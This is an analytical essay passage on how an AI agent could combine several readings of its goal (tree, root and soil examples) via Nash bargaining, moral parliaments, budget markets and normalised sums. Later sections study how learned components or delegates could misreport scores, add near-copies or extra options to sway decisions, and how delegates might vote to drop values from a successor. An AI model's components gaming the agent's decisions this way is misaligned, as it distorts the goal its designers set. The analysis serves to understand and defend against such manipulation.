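The condition compares the ratio of the weights with the fraction of each reading's gain that is at stake. Even a reading with a large weight loses if the choice affects only a tiny fraction of its gain.

For example, suppose that Trunk has a weight of 0.99 and Soil has 0.01. Plan A produces 1,001 trunks, and plan B produces 1,000 and disturbs less soil. Trunk's disagreement score is 0, so its score under plan B is 1,000 units above that, and it has 1 unit at stake. Soil's disagreement score equals its score for plan A, so its whole gain is at stake and the last fraction is 1. The left-hand side is 0.01/0.99, about 0.0101, and the right-hand side is 0.001, so Soil gets plan B for certain. The result would be the same if Trunk's score under plan B were any distance greater than 99 units above its disagreement score.

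If we instead set Trunk's disagreement score to 1,000, which is its score for the worse of the two plans, the agent chooses plan A with probability 0.99. The plans, weights and preferences are the same in both cases. A score of 0 might come from a third option that nobody intends to choose, such as clearing the site.

Plan B can be defended on the ground that Trunk gives up only a thousandth of what it gained from the deal, but only if losing all the trees was a real prospect. For readings inside one agent, that prospect may be a result of how the designer chose to define disagreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unsurprising that a theory in a very weak bargaining position loses, but that this is no comfort to anyone who finds fanaticism objectionable. They think it unclear whether real cases meet the condition, since that depends partly on where the disagreement point is set.

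When there are two options and the disagreement point is the random dictator, no single reading can block both. The trunk reading would be guaranteed 1,000.99 trunks on average, so it could veto plan B.

### What a designer has to justify

A high disagreement score gives a reading a veto, and a low one weakens its position, so no choice of scores protects the agent equally well against Purity and against the outright win of a low-weight reading. A designer could compromise by guaranteeing each reading only the fraction of its range that equals its weight. Purity, whose scores run from −100 to 0, would then get a disagreement score of −99.9. The random dictator always gives each reading at least its guaranteed score, so an agreement always exists. Under this rule, with Purity included, the agent picks Mixed with probability over 0.99. But felling by hand still lowers Trunk's score and moves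 the agent to Seed.

The designer of an agent that will change its world model faces a constraint that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's morally uncertain person does not. The designer cannot write down scores for Trunk, Root and Soil in advance, because those readings don't exist until the old model fails, and so has to write down a method for producing the scores instead. If the designer later adjusts that method to get acceptable advice, the designer is making the choice that the bargain was supposed to make.

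Each method needs its own defence. A designer who uses inaction must explain what counts as doing nothing, and why the state of the wood on the day the model changed should have priority over every reading's plans for it. A designer who uses worst scores must explain why options that the agent would never take should affect the bargain. A designer who uses the random dictator must explain why a reading with a thousandth of the weight should be able to hold the others to a lottery when another option scores higher on all of them. The random dictator seems the easiest to defend in principle, since the agent could actually carry it out and it needs no common unit, but its vetoes make it risky for an agent that considers many far-fetched readings. Worst undominated scores seem safer for such an agent. Under both of these methods, the disagreement point depends on the readings' own scores, so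 a reading might gain from a false score or a threat.

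## A parliament of delegates, and dividing resources between readings

The moral parliament describes the process of negotiation, which Nash's formula leaves out, but has no formula for the result. Philosophers proposed it for moral uncertainty ten years before Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. If an agent's goal has several readings, each reading gets delegates in proportion to its weight.

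### From metaphor to procedure

According to Newberry and Ord, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom described it in a January 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*. His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly choose whatever suits her, but the utilitarian delegates could trade their influence on minor issues for concessions on the issue they think most important. She might then live selfishly and donate part of her income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that seemed roughly right, but admitted it left a good deal undetermined.

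By late 2014, readers of the LessWrong forum were trying to fill in the details. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* invited them to work together through many small comments, as mathematicians do in the Polymath projects. One commenter soon found a difficulty that arises when there is only one decision to make. Suppose option A is vastly worse than option B on the first theory, but very slightly better on the second. If the second theory has slightly more credence, it has more delegates, and they choose A. The first theory's delegates can't bargain for B, because there is no other decision on which they could give way. Other commenters suggested adding dummy bills that the delegates would believe to be real, or making the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up.

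The discussion also produced a worked case in which a parliament of bargaining delegates decides differently from a normalised sum. A person will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, and the two are equally likely. Theory 1 has a credence of 2/3, prefers A and C, and has twice as much at stake in the first choice as in the second. Theory 2 has a credence of 1/3, prefers B and D, and has twice as much at stake in the second choice as in the first. Any normalisation that treats the theories alike gives them the same unit, so A easily beats B, while C and D tie because 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. The commenters calculated that a Nash bargain with the random dictator as the disagreement point picks A for certain and C with probability 1/4.

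### The tree example in parliament

Newberry and Ord turned the metaphor into a procedure. Their parliament might have a hundred delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, and agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This rule, called proportional chances voting, resembles the random dictator because it can be run by drawing a single ballot from a box, but the ballot may name a compromise that nobody ranks first.

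In the tree example, Trunk has 50 delegates, Root has 40 and Soil has 10. The table shows the expected scores if no delegates make a deal, if Trunk's and Root's delegates agree to vote for Mixed, and if everybody does.

| Deal | Votes | Trunk | Root | Soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clone 50, Seed 40, Leave alone 10 | 6.6 | 5 | −5.8 |
| Trunk and Root | Mixed 90, Leave alone 10 | 7.2 | 6.3 | −3.6 |
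| All three | Mixed 100 | 8 | 7 | −4 |

The deal between Trunk and Root is better than no deal for all three readings, including Soil, which contributes nothing to it. Soil's delegates would lower their expected score by joining, so they do best to keep voting for Leave alone while the others make the deal, unless the others refuse to make it without them.

Even the deal between Trunk and Root holds only if promises are binding. Each vote shifts the probability by one percentage point, so a Trunk delegate who breaks the promise and votes for Clone raises Trunk's expected score by 0.02. A Root delegate who goes back to voting for Seed raises Root's by 0.03. If everyone reasons this way, the vote returns to the result in the first row.

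Newberry and Ord's rules specify the number of delegates, the form of the ballot and the chance that each option gets. They leave open whether promises bind, who makes the first offer, and how the delegates divide the gains when several compromises are possible. They also don't guarantee that anyone will think of Mixed if it isn't already on the agenda. These gaps do little harm in this example, because Mixed is so much better than the alternatives that most negotiations would choose it.

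In other cases the result depends on guesswork. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that adds vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a ban on pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Newberry and Ord judge that her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since nobody strongly objects to it. But only the ten delegates who care about clams strongly object to the linguine, and they have little to trade in a single decision, so one could argue with equal confidence that the linguine would win.

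### A lottery that never takes place

Drawing a ballot at random can select an option that almost every delegate rejects. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a method Bostrom's post had already described. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the person then takes the option with the most votes.

The delegates compromise because they falsely believe that a lottery will decide the vote. Suppose Trunk has 51 delegates, Root 39 and Soil 10. If Trunk's delegates know that the option with the most votes wins, they vote for Clone and score 10 without anyone's help. If they expect a lottery, voting for Clone without a deal gives them only about 6.7 on average, so they accept Mixed, which gives them 8.

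In a thought experiment, one can stipulate that the delegates do not know how the decision will really be made, but an agent that has to simulate them will find it harder to keep them ignorant. The readings are utility functions over outcomes in the agent's new world model, so the delegates must use that model to predict each option's outcome. The agent's own later decisions affect the woods, so a good model includes the agent and its decision rule. A delegate who consults it will find out that there is no lottery. The agent's records could also reveal this, since they would show that the option with the most votes had won every time. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would notice, at least over time.

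The agent could remove the rule from the delegates' copy of the model, but the delegates would then be bargaining on wrong forecasts. In the earlier case, the agent has a thousand woods and can only clone or sow each one. Root's delegates, with 4/9 of the votes, would expect it to sow about 444, but it would clone all thousand.

A better solution is to leave out the simulated beliefs. The agent can calculate which bargain the readings would reach if a lottery were going to decide, then take the option that lottery makes most likely. Kaczmarek and colleagues offered this rule as an alternative to the lottery in their trolley case, arguing that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite action, which a lottery does not. The calculation contains no delegates with beliefs, so no delegate is deceived. The procedure is then a bargaining formula followed by a separate rule for choosing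 one option from the lottery, and the picture of a parliament adds nothing to it.

Choosing the option with the most votes can also fail when two nearly identical options split the vote. Suppose 40 delegates vote for Clone and 60 want the mixed method, which the agent could carry out in spring or in autumn. Delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to agree on a season, since their chance of getting the mixed method is 60% however they divide their votes. If they split evenly, Clone wins with 40 votes against 30 for each season. Commenters on *Polymath-style attack* suggested approval voting, in which delegates may support several options, or eliminating options in rounds, with delegates believing each round to be the only vote.

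The expected lottery also weakens one of Newberry and Ord's arguments for the parliament. They imagine two theories and two options, each excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other. Intuitively, an option that is fairly good on both would be better, and they say it is difficult to get this result from a weighted sum. Suppose A scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, B scores 1 and 10, and the compromise scores 4 on both. The compromise never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights and units. But delegates who expect a lottery would not all vote for it either. If they vote for their favourites, the two theories' expected scores add up to 11, whatever the credences, while the compromise's scores add up to 8. At least one side would lose by agreeing to it, so the person ends up with A or B. With equal numbers of delegates, both sides gain from the compromise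 only if it scores more than 5.5 on both theories, and it would then also have the highest sum with equal weights.

### Cycles, regrets and ideal government

Voting can also make a person's choices inconsistent. Newberry and Ord give the standard example, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Three theories have a third of the delegates each. From best to worst, the first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the person's choices form a cycle, as they did when she normalised one decision at a time. When only two options are available, the delegates have nothing to trade, so negotiation cannot help. The four options in the tree example do not produce a cycle. Leave alone loses to each of the other three options by 90 votes to 10,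 and those three tie with one another at 50 votes each.

Decisions made separately can also produce an overall outcome that every delegate regrets. Suppose the three readings have equal numbers of delegates, and the agent considers one proposal for each of three woods, comparing each proposal with doing nothing.

| Proposal | Trunk | Root | Soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wood | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Second wood | 1 | −3 | 1 |
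| Third wood | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Two thirds of the delegates support each proposal, so all three pass, and every reading scores lower than if the agent had rejected them all. If the delegates voted on the three woods together, they could agree to reject all three. Voting on every decision together is as impractical here as it was for Nash bargaining, so Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for the kinds of decision where common sense suggests it.

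They reply to the charge of inconsistency by arguing that any rival has a similar problem. They cite work by the philosopher Nick Beckstead on ordinary uncertainty, which shows that every approach is reckless about tiny probabilities of huge gains, too timid, or intransitive. A parliament avoids recklessness, which corresponds to fanaticism, so it must be too timid or intransitive. This is a fair defence of the parliament against a weighted sum with fixed units, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the parliament and other rules that resist fanaticism, such as a single Nash bargain over all the decisions the agent can foresee.

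Newberry and Ord also consider the objection that nobody agrees on how a parliament should work. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, so specifying the right moral parliament may be as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They see this as a challenge to overcome, and remark that it would hardly have surprised Plato, who compared justice in the soul with justice in the state.

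The objection is more serious than that reply suggests, because almost any rule can count as a parliament. Newberry and Ord point out that following one's favourite theory amounts to a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power, and maximising expected choiceworthiness is equivalent to range voting without negotiation. Calling a method a parliament therefore gives an agent very little guidance until someone chooses the voting rule.

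Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, a simulation from a research organisation that advises donors, shows how much the allocation of resources depends on the choice of rule. Users fill a parliament with delegates who hold different worldviews and divide money between 19 hypothetical charitable projects. The researchers based one parliament on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, so about two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. They applied different rules to the same delegates and nine of the projects. Following the largest group favoured projects to prevent global catastrophes. Under the weighted sum, the money went to work on AI and the welfare of shrimp. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, while approval voting spread the money across causes. Nash bargaining and a market in which each worldview controls its own budget spread it most widely.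 The team found its own inputs hard to agree on, so the particular allocations mean little. The differences between them are still good evidence that the rule matters, since the delegates and projects stayed the same.

An agent that can alter itself raises a further problem. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack* reported that two workshops in Boston had failed to solve a problem called ensemble stability. Suppose the agent is about to build a more powerful successor, and a proposal would leave out some of the agent's current value systems. Delegates for the value systems that would be kept support the proposal, and the rest oppose it. In the tree example, Trunk's and Root's 90 delegates could vote to build a successor without Soil. Another commenter suggested that delegates might agree never to support such proposals, if they did so before they knew which ones would come up. But delegates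 who expected to get the first chance to exclude their opponents might refuse.

### Giving each reading a budget

Each reading could have a share of the agent's resources instead of votes. The philosopher Michael Plant sketches this for moral theories in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). He imagines dividing a person's money and time between "sub-agents", each fully committed to one theory, in proportion to her credence in each theory. If the sub-agents agree on the best use of the money, they spend it together. If their priorities are unrelated, as with AI safety and poverty, each spends its share on its own cause. If their projects would cancel each other out, they look for a trade.

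Kaczmarek and colleagues made the idea more precise and called it the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or sign contracts with one another. If a contract would benefit both sides, its terms are those that maximise the Nash product, and the disagreement point is what happens if each spends its share separately. This disagreement point is better justified than one chosen to produce good advice, because it follows from who owns what.

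Their main example is Jane, who is giving away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. She could fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. Let $f$, $c$ and $m$ be the fractions of her money that go to each. The two theories score the result as

$$10f - 10c + 3m \quad\text{and}\quad -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

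If each representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, the effects cancel and both theories score 0. If both fund bed nets, both score 3. The product of the two scores is $9m^2 - 100(f-c)^2$. Since $f+c+m=1$, this is largest when all the money goes to bed nets ($m=1$).

In the tree example, suppose the budget is 100 dollars and each dollar spent on a method yields a hundredth of that method's scores. Without trade, Trunk's representative spends 50 dollars on cloning, Root's spends 40 on seed, and Soil's leaves 10 unspent. The scores are 6.6 for Trunk, 5 for Root and −5.8 for Soil. These are the random dictator's expected scores, because shares of the budget have replaced probabilities in the same sum, but the agent now gets them for certain. If all three representatives then agree to spend the whole budget on Mixed, the scores rise to 8, 7 and −4. This is also the Nash bargain,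 since the possible divisions of the budget give the same range of scores as the lotteries.

A market may also remove the veto of Purity, the far-fetched reading that could hold the others to the random-dictator lottery. In a market, Trunk's and Root's representatives can agree to spend their 90% of the budget on Mixed without the consent of Purity's representative. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe deals between pairs of representatives but do not settle whether a third can object to a contract that harms it. If third parties cannot object, Purity loses its veto, but readings with substantial weights also lose their protection. Allowing objections would give the market the same problem as the bargain with a random-dictator disagreement point.

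A market also handles a theory that values all outcomes equally better than Nash bargaining does. Such a theory makes every Nash product zero, but in a market it owns money that its representative doesn't mind anyone spending. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss George, who mostly believes that giving his savings to charity is good but optional, and has some credence in a theory that requires him to give them away. They say that George may donate everything or only the share that belongs to the demanding theory.

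The compromise depends on the assumption that half the money buys half the result. Suppose that cloning needs a machine costing 60 dollars, and that the mixed method needs it too. With the whole budget, every method still yields the scores in the original table. But Trunk's representative has only 50 dollars, so the best thing it can buy alone is seed. Without a deal, 90 dollars now go on seed, and the scores are 3.6 for Trunk, 9 for Root and −1.8 for Soil. Switching to Mixed would lower Root's score by 2 points and would lower Soil's too. No other use of the budget raises Trunk's score without lowering Root's or Soil's, so the agent sows seed. The machine's price has changed the compromise, although the readings' weights and their scores for the four options are the same as before.

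### When the decision cannot be divided

Sometimes the agent has to choose one method for the whole wood. Plant considers a similar problem for a person choosing between meat and salad in a restaurant. She has 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that either meal is permissible, and she would prefer the meat. A plate of part meat and part salad is a poor compromise, because it is still seriously wrong on the first theory and hardly better than salad on the second. A lottery ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Letting the theory with more credence override the other is the same as following her favourite theory.

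Plant prefers a deal that plays out over time. He compares it with two friends meeting for dinner. One eats only vegan food, and the other mildly prefers meat. They go to vegan restaurants, and the second friend chooses the bar next time. In the same way, the person might eat the salad now and do more charity work later, which the theory that permits meat might value more. Plant argues that the stronger sub-agent would usually cooperate, because the weaker one owns a share of the future resources and could refuse to help later.

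For an agent with several readings, such a deal requires a record of what each reading's representative has promised. If Trunk's representative accepts Seed in one wood in return for Clone in the next, the agent has to honour that promise. The agent's world model may change again before then, and Root might have split into two readings or disappeared. Neither Plant nor Kaczmarek and colleagues say who would take on Root's obligations. If there is no later decision to trade, the agent must fall back on the lottery or on its most likely result.

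Some people doubt that a market is a good model of a single decision-maker. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the simulation's rules, notes that it is odd to suppose that each of a person's beliefs, even those she thinks unlikely, can control some of her actions, especially if the beliefs work against each other. Voting seems closer to how an individual decides, because every theory goes through a single body that then acts. A market more literally describes a charity or a community, whose members do control resources separately. An agent with one budget and one plan is more like the individual, so its designer would need a reason other than realism to divide the budget into shares. The best available reason may be that, when returns are proportional to spending, shares guarantee every reading something without a lottery.

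### Parliaments made of language models

An automated parliament replaces the imaginary delegates with language models. In one proposed design, each delegate represents a theory or an interest and consists of three models. A generator writes an answer to a question in line with the delegate's theory. A modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest. An evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 1. During training, the modifier earns a bonus for producing the most popular answer only if its own evaluator scores that answer highly enough. This is meant to discourage delegates from just trying to please everybody.

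The system then weights each theory's scores by the credence in that theory and picks the answer with the highest total. Although the designers took the idea from Newberry and Ord, this last step is a weighted sum, not proportional chances voting. Adding the scores assumes that 0.8 means the same thing to every evaluator, the assumption that bargaining was supposed to avoid.

The designers have tested the evaluators but not the generators or modifiers, so there is no evidence yet that such delegates can find a compromise like Mixed. They gave the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, each with human scores for how well it fitted deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The chatbots then scored 20 new answers. Their total squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78 respectively, compared with 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6 for versions without examples that were supposed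 to give one score for all three theories. Because the two versions differed in both the examples and the number of scores, it is unclear which change helped. The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because giving each answer the average of its three human scores would have produced an error of about 2.8, lower than any chatbot's.

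## How a reading can gain by misreporting or by threats

A delegate in a parliament or a representative in a market can lie. But nobody can misreport anything if the agent writes down its three formulas, applies them to its own forecasts and adds up the results. Trunk, for example, is a formula that counts trunks, and nothing in it can choose to report 0 when the count is 8.

### When tactics are real

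Tactics become possible when a reading has a sponsor, meaning something that gains from the reading's success and also controls the scores that the agent uses for it. In a simulated parliament, the sponsor is a delegate that can work out which statements will serve its reading best. In an agent that learns its readings, the sponsor may be one of the agent's own components. If training strengthens components according to how much they influence decisions, it will favour those with exaggerated scores, even if none of them has anything like an intention to deceive. Researchers have seen tactical voting emerge in agents trained to vote between reward functions. The sponsor may also be a person, such as a programmer who draws up the lists of readings and options and already wants the agent to clone.

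A person's influence can be hard to spot, because false scores can look like an honest interpretation. Suppose the programmer adds a reading called Dense, on which "more trees" means a dense wood, so that anything short of ten new trunks counts for nothing. Dense scores Leave alone 0, Clone 10, Seed 0 and Mixed 0. Somebody lying on behalf of Trunk would report the same numbers, so nobody can tell from the table whether the programmer was sincere.

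A component that cannot misreport its scores may still come to hold different ones. If extreme scores bring influence, training can produce a component whose reading really is extreme, and no test for dishonesty would catch it. An honest mistake that produced the same scores as a lie would also have the same effect on the decision.

### What the theorems rule out

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the central result about tactical voting. It covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance and lets voters rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one voter always gets their way or some voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

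Normalised sums use scores instead of rankings, but Gibbard also proved a broader theorem that covers them. If a procedure has no dictator and at least three possible outcomes, some voter's best ballot depends on how the others vote. Armstrong applies this theorem to utility functions and concludes that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one utility function a dictator.

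The first theorem doesn't apply to the random dictator, because that rule uses chance. Trunk's sponsor gains nothing by naming an option other than Clone, because its ballot matters only if the agent draws it, and the agent then does what the ballot names. In 1977 Gibbard showed that when there are three or more options, this is the only rule based on rankings that never rewards a false ballot, treats voters alike and always adopts an option that everybody ranks first. Gibbard's result doesn't contradict Armstrong's remark, because all three readings score Mixed above the lottery, so the lottery fails to respect a unanimous preference.

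Another way to prevent misreporting is to restrict the preferences that voters can have. If the options lie along a line and each voter's scores rise up to a favourite and fall beyond it, voters have no reason to lie under a rule that picks the median favourite. The tree example fits this pattern when the options are ordered Leave alone, Seed, Mixed, Clone. Trunk's scores rise all the way (0, 4, 8, 10), Root's peak at Seed (0, 10, 7, 2), and Soil's fall all the way (0, −2, −4, −10).

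The favourites carry weights of 0.1 at Leave alone, 0.4 at Seed and 0.5 at Clone. Half the weight is at Clone and half at Seed or below, so any option from Seed to Clone is a median. If the designer has announced in advance that Mixed wins whenever it is a median, the agent picks Mixed, and no sponsor can do better by naming a false favourite. Trunk's sponsor could only move the median away from Clone, and Root's could only add medians further from Clone without removing Mixed.

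This protection is fragile. If Trunk had a weight of 0.51, the median would be Clone, however little Trunk had at stake. The far-fetched Purity reading also breaks the pattern, because it rates Mixed very low but Seed and Clone nearly as high as its favourite, Leave alone. Suppose Purity takes its weight of 0.001 from Soil. If Purity's sponsor truthfully names Leave alone, the agent still picks Mixed, which Purity scores −100. If the sponsor names Clone instead, the agent picks Clone, which Purity scores −1.

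### Exaggeration under range and variance

Suppose that, under range normalisation, Trunk's sponsor reports 0 for everything except Clone, or Root's sponsor reports 0 for everything except Seed. The table gives the winner and its true scores in each case.

| Who exaggerates | Winner | Runner-up | Trunk | Root | Soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Mixed (0.74) | Seed (0.68) | 8 | 7 | −4 |
| Trunk's sponsor | Clone (0.58) | Seed (0.48) | 10 | 2 | −10 |
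| Root's sponsor | Seed (0.68) | Clone (0.50) | 4 | 10 | −2 |
| Both | Clone (0.50) | Seed (0.48) | 10 | 2 | −10 |

Trunk's sponsor does better by exaggerating, whatever Root's sponsor does. Root's sponsor cannot then rescue the compromise, because Mixed gets no support from Trunk, which has half the weight. If Soil's sponsor also exaggerates and gives Seed the top score, Seed only ties with Clone at 0.5. A reading with more than half the weight can always get its favourite by exaggerating, since an option with the top score from that reading and 0 from the rest beats any option with the opposite scores.

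Variance normalisation picks the same winner in all four cases. When only Trunk's sponsor exaggerates, Clone beats Seed by 1.09 to 0.96. The false report raises Trunk's standard deviation from 3.84 to 4.33, which shrinks its scores slightly, but it also widens the reported gap between Clone and Mixed from 2 points to 10.

### Why variance rewards honesty under ignorance

Trunk's sponsor could choose a profitable lie because it knew the other readings' scores. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a 2013 note on normalising variance, showed that the method resists lying, in a certain sense, when a utility function is chosen without knowledge of the others. Armstrong did not fully understand the point, but the reason can be worked out from the earlier argument about voting power.

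Write $u$ for a reading's true scores and $v$ for the reported scores after normalisation. As before, the chance that the report breaks a near-tie between two options is proportional to the gap between them in $v$, but the benefit is the gap in $u$. If a near-tie is equally likely between any two options, the expected benefit is proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{pairs } o,\,o'} \left(v(o)-v(o')\right)\left(u(o)-u(o')\right) = n^2\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u\,\rho,$$

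where $n$ is the number of options, $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the true and reported scores. Variance normalisation fixes $\sigma_v$ at 1, and the sponsor cannot change $\sigma_u$. All it can improve is the correlation, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the report is honest. Range normalisation leaves $\sigma_v$ free, so the sponsor can raise it by pushing middling scores to the ends of the scale.

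Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reprints a passage from Samuel Merrill's 1988 book that describes the same method for elections. Voters rate candidates from 0 to 100, and the count adds up the variance-normalised ratings, which Merrill calls standard scores. In Merrill's example, a voter has utilities of 100, 70, 50 and 0 for four candidates. If the count adds up the raw ratings, exaggerating them to 100, 100, 0 and 0 raises the ballot's expected value from 3,533 to 4,000. With standard scores, the same exaggeration lowers it from 97.1 to 80.

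Merrill's figures are the products in the formula above, averaged over the six pairs of candidates. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for Trunk. Only numbers in the same column can be compared.

| Trunk's reported scores (Leave alone, Clone, Seed, Mixed) | Scores added on a fixed scale | Variance-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 4, 8 (honest) | 39.3 | 10.2 |
| 0, 10, 0, 10 | 46.7 | 9.3 |
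| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 30.0 | 6.9 |

If the sponsor doesn't know the other scores, the report that won Clone for Trunk is the worst of the three under both rules. Under range normalisation, such a sponsor would give full marks to every option with an above-average score and nothing to the rest, which amounts to approval voting.

Merrill explains this geometrically. A fixed scale confines possible ballots to a cube, and a voter who wants the most influence picks a corner. Standard scores confine them to part of a sphere, which has no corners, so every ballot is equally extreme and the voter picks the one pointing in the direction of their utilities. James Coleman had reached an equivalent rule in 1982 by asking how to transform votes so that voters do best by casting them in proportion to their utilities.

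The result depends on every pair being equally likely to tie. Merrill notes that if some ties are more likely than others, the best ballot still uses the whole scale but may no longer be proportional to the voter's utilities. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, describes the condition as voters sharing beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. He also reports that the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned strongly against variance normalisation. Quinn objects that voters rarely share such beliefs, that this type of rule (he named quadratic voting) encourages particularly bad tactical voting, and that we should judge a voting method by the quality of its results as well as by whether it rewards honesty.

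The tree example shows how a tactical report can leave a reading worse off under variance normalisation. Suppose Trunk's sponsor wrongly believes that only Clone and Mixed can win. To make the gap between them as wide as possible at a fixed standard deviation, the sponsor has to put the other options exactly halfway between them, so it reports Clone 10, Mixed 0, and Leave alone and Seed 5 each. Seed then wins by 1.66 to 1.35 for Clone, and Trunk gets 4 instead of 8. Under range normalisation the same false belief does no harm, because the sponsor can report 0 for Seed and Leave alone and still have the widest possible gap between Clone and Mixed, and Clone wins.

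Demski did not follow all of Quinn's reasoning, but he came to think that range normalisation was probably better in practice, because tactical voters turn it into approval voting, which works fairly well. Even under range normalisation, extreme ballots are not always best. Suppose a voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, and knows that the other votes total either 1, 1.1 and 1 or 0, 1.1 and 1.2. An honest ballot of 1, 0.5 and 0 elects A in the first case and B in the second. The ballot 1, 0, 0 elects A in the first case and C in the second, and 1, 1, 0 elects B in both.

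The choice between variance and range normalisation for an agent's readings should depend on what the sponsors of those readings know. A programmer who writes down a reading before seeing the others or the options is close to Merrill's ignorant voter. Delegates who share the agent's world model and can read one another's scores are not ignorant in this way. Hiding the scores from them would bring back the problem of keeping delegates ignorant of how the vote really works.

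### Lies in a Nash bargain

The extreme lie fails under Nash bargaining when the disagreement point is set at the worst available scores. If Trunk's sponsor reports 0 for everything except Clone, Mixed appears to give Trunk no gain, so the bargain replaces Mixed with a lottery between Clone (probability 0.59) and Seed (0.41). Trunk's true expected score is then about 7.5, compared with 8 for honest reporting. Because the bargain maximises the product of the parties' gains, hiding Trunk's gain from Mixed weakens the case for that compromise.

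A milder lie does work. Suppose Trunk's sponsor reports 0 for Seed and 5 for Mixed. The bargain then clones with probability 0.15 and otherwise uses the mixed method, which gives Trunk about 8.3. Root's sponsor can do the same by reporting 0 for Clone and 5 for Mixed. If only Root's sponsor lies, the bargain shifts towards Seed and Root's expected score rises from 7 to about 8.2. If both sponsors tell these lies, the bargain is Mixed with certainty, as if both had been honest, whereas mutual exaggeration destroyed the compromise under range normalisation. But these two lies happen to cancel, and the rule doesn't guarantee that lies will.

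The simplest defence against all these lies is to leave sponsors nothing to report. If the agent stores Trunk as a formula and counts the trunks itself, Mixed scores 8 regardless of what score the sponsor would prefer. The agent can also test a new reading against cases that the old model described correctly. Dense fails this test because the old goal valued eight more oaks, each with its own roots and soil, and Dense assigns them no value. The first defence depends on the agent's access to the formula, and a learned component may not have one that anyone can inspect. A careful sponsor can pass the test by confining the distortion to cases that the old model never covered, for instance by claiming that trunks on shared roots count only in groups of ten.

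### Near-copies of a reading

A sponsor that cannot falsify scores might still gain by adding more versions of its reading. Suppose the agent gives every reading on its list the same weight and adds up range-normalised scores. With Trunk, Root and Soil on the list, Seed wins with 0.73 to Mixed's 0.70. If the programmer adds a second version of Trunk, perhaps "trunks taller than a person", with the same scores for the four options, Mixed wins. With six versions of Trunk, Clone wins by 0.78 to 0.76.

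The defence is to make copies of a reading share one weight. Splitting Trunk's 0.5 between identical copies then leaves the range-normalised sum, the random dictator and the Nash bargain unchanged. But somebody must decide which readings are copies, and a sponsor can vary the wording until the readings look independent. Grouping readings by how they score the current options won't settle this either, since two readings may agree about these four options and disagree about a fifth.

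Grouping readings before combining them can change how much each one counts. In the discussion of *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a commenter listed some desirable properties of a normalisation method, including that each agent should want to submit its true utility function, and that the result should stay the same if you divide the utility functions into groups, combine each group and then combine the results. Range normalisation has neither property. If the agent first combines Trunk and Root, their disagreements partly cancel and the combined scores run only from 0 to 0.76. Normalising again stretches them back to a range of 1, so Trunk and Root count 1.32 times as much against Soil as they would without grouping. The agent can avoid most of this distortion by grouping only readings that share a unit and nearly agree, but it must be able to identify them.

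When the random dictator is the disagreement point, a near-copy can do more harm with less weight. Suppose Dense takes any part of Trunk's 0.5, however small. The random dictator still clones with probability 0.5, so only agreements that clone at least half the time meet Dense's minimum. The only lottery that also meets the minimums of Trunk, Root and Soil is then the random dictator itself. This rules out the compromise and lowers Trunk's expected score from 8 to 6.6. A disagreement point based on worst undominated scores would remove Dense's veto, but it would leave the agent vulnerable to options like felling by hand.

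### Adding options to the menu

An option nobody would choose can change a reading's scale, as Fell did, and a sponsor can exploit this with much less drastic options. Under range normalisation, Root's sponsor can move the agent from Mixed to Seed by adding an option that Trunk scores below about −4.3 and that leaves the other readings' ranges unchanged. For example, if the added option is to cut down five trees with heavy machines, and Trunk scores it −5, Root 0 and Soil −10, Seed beats Mixed by 0.513 to 0.507. Trunk's sponsor would need a more extreme option, one that Root scores below −40, to move the agent from Mixed to Clone.

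Deleting dominated options before normalising blocks this move, but a sponsor who can also add readings can get round the defence by adding one that scores the bad option highest. The option is then undominated, even if the new reading's weight is close to zero.

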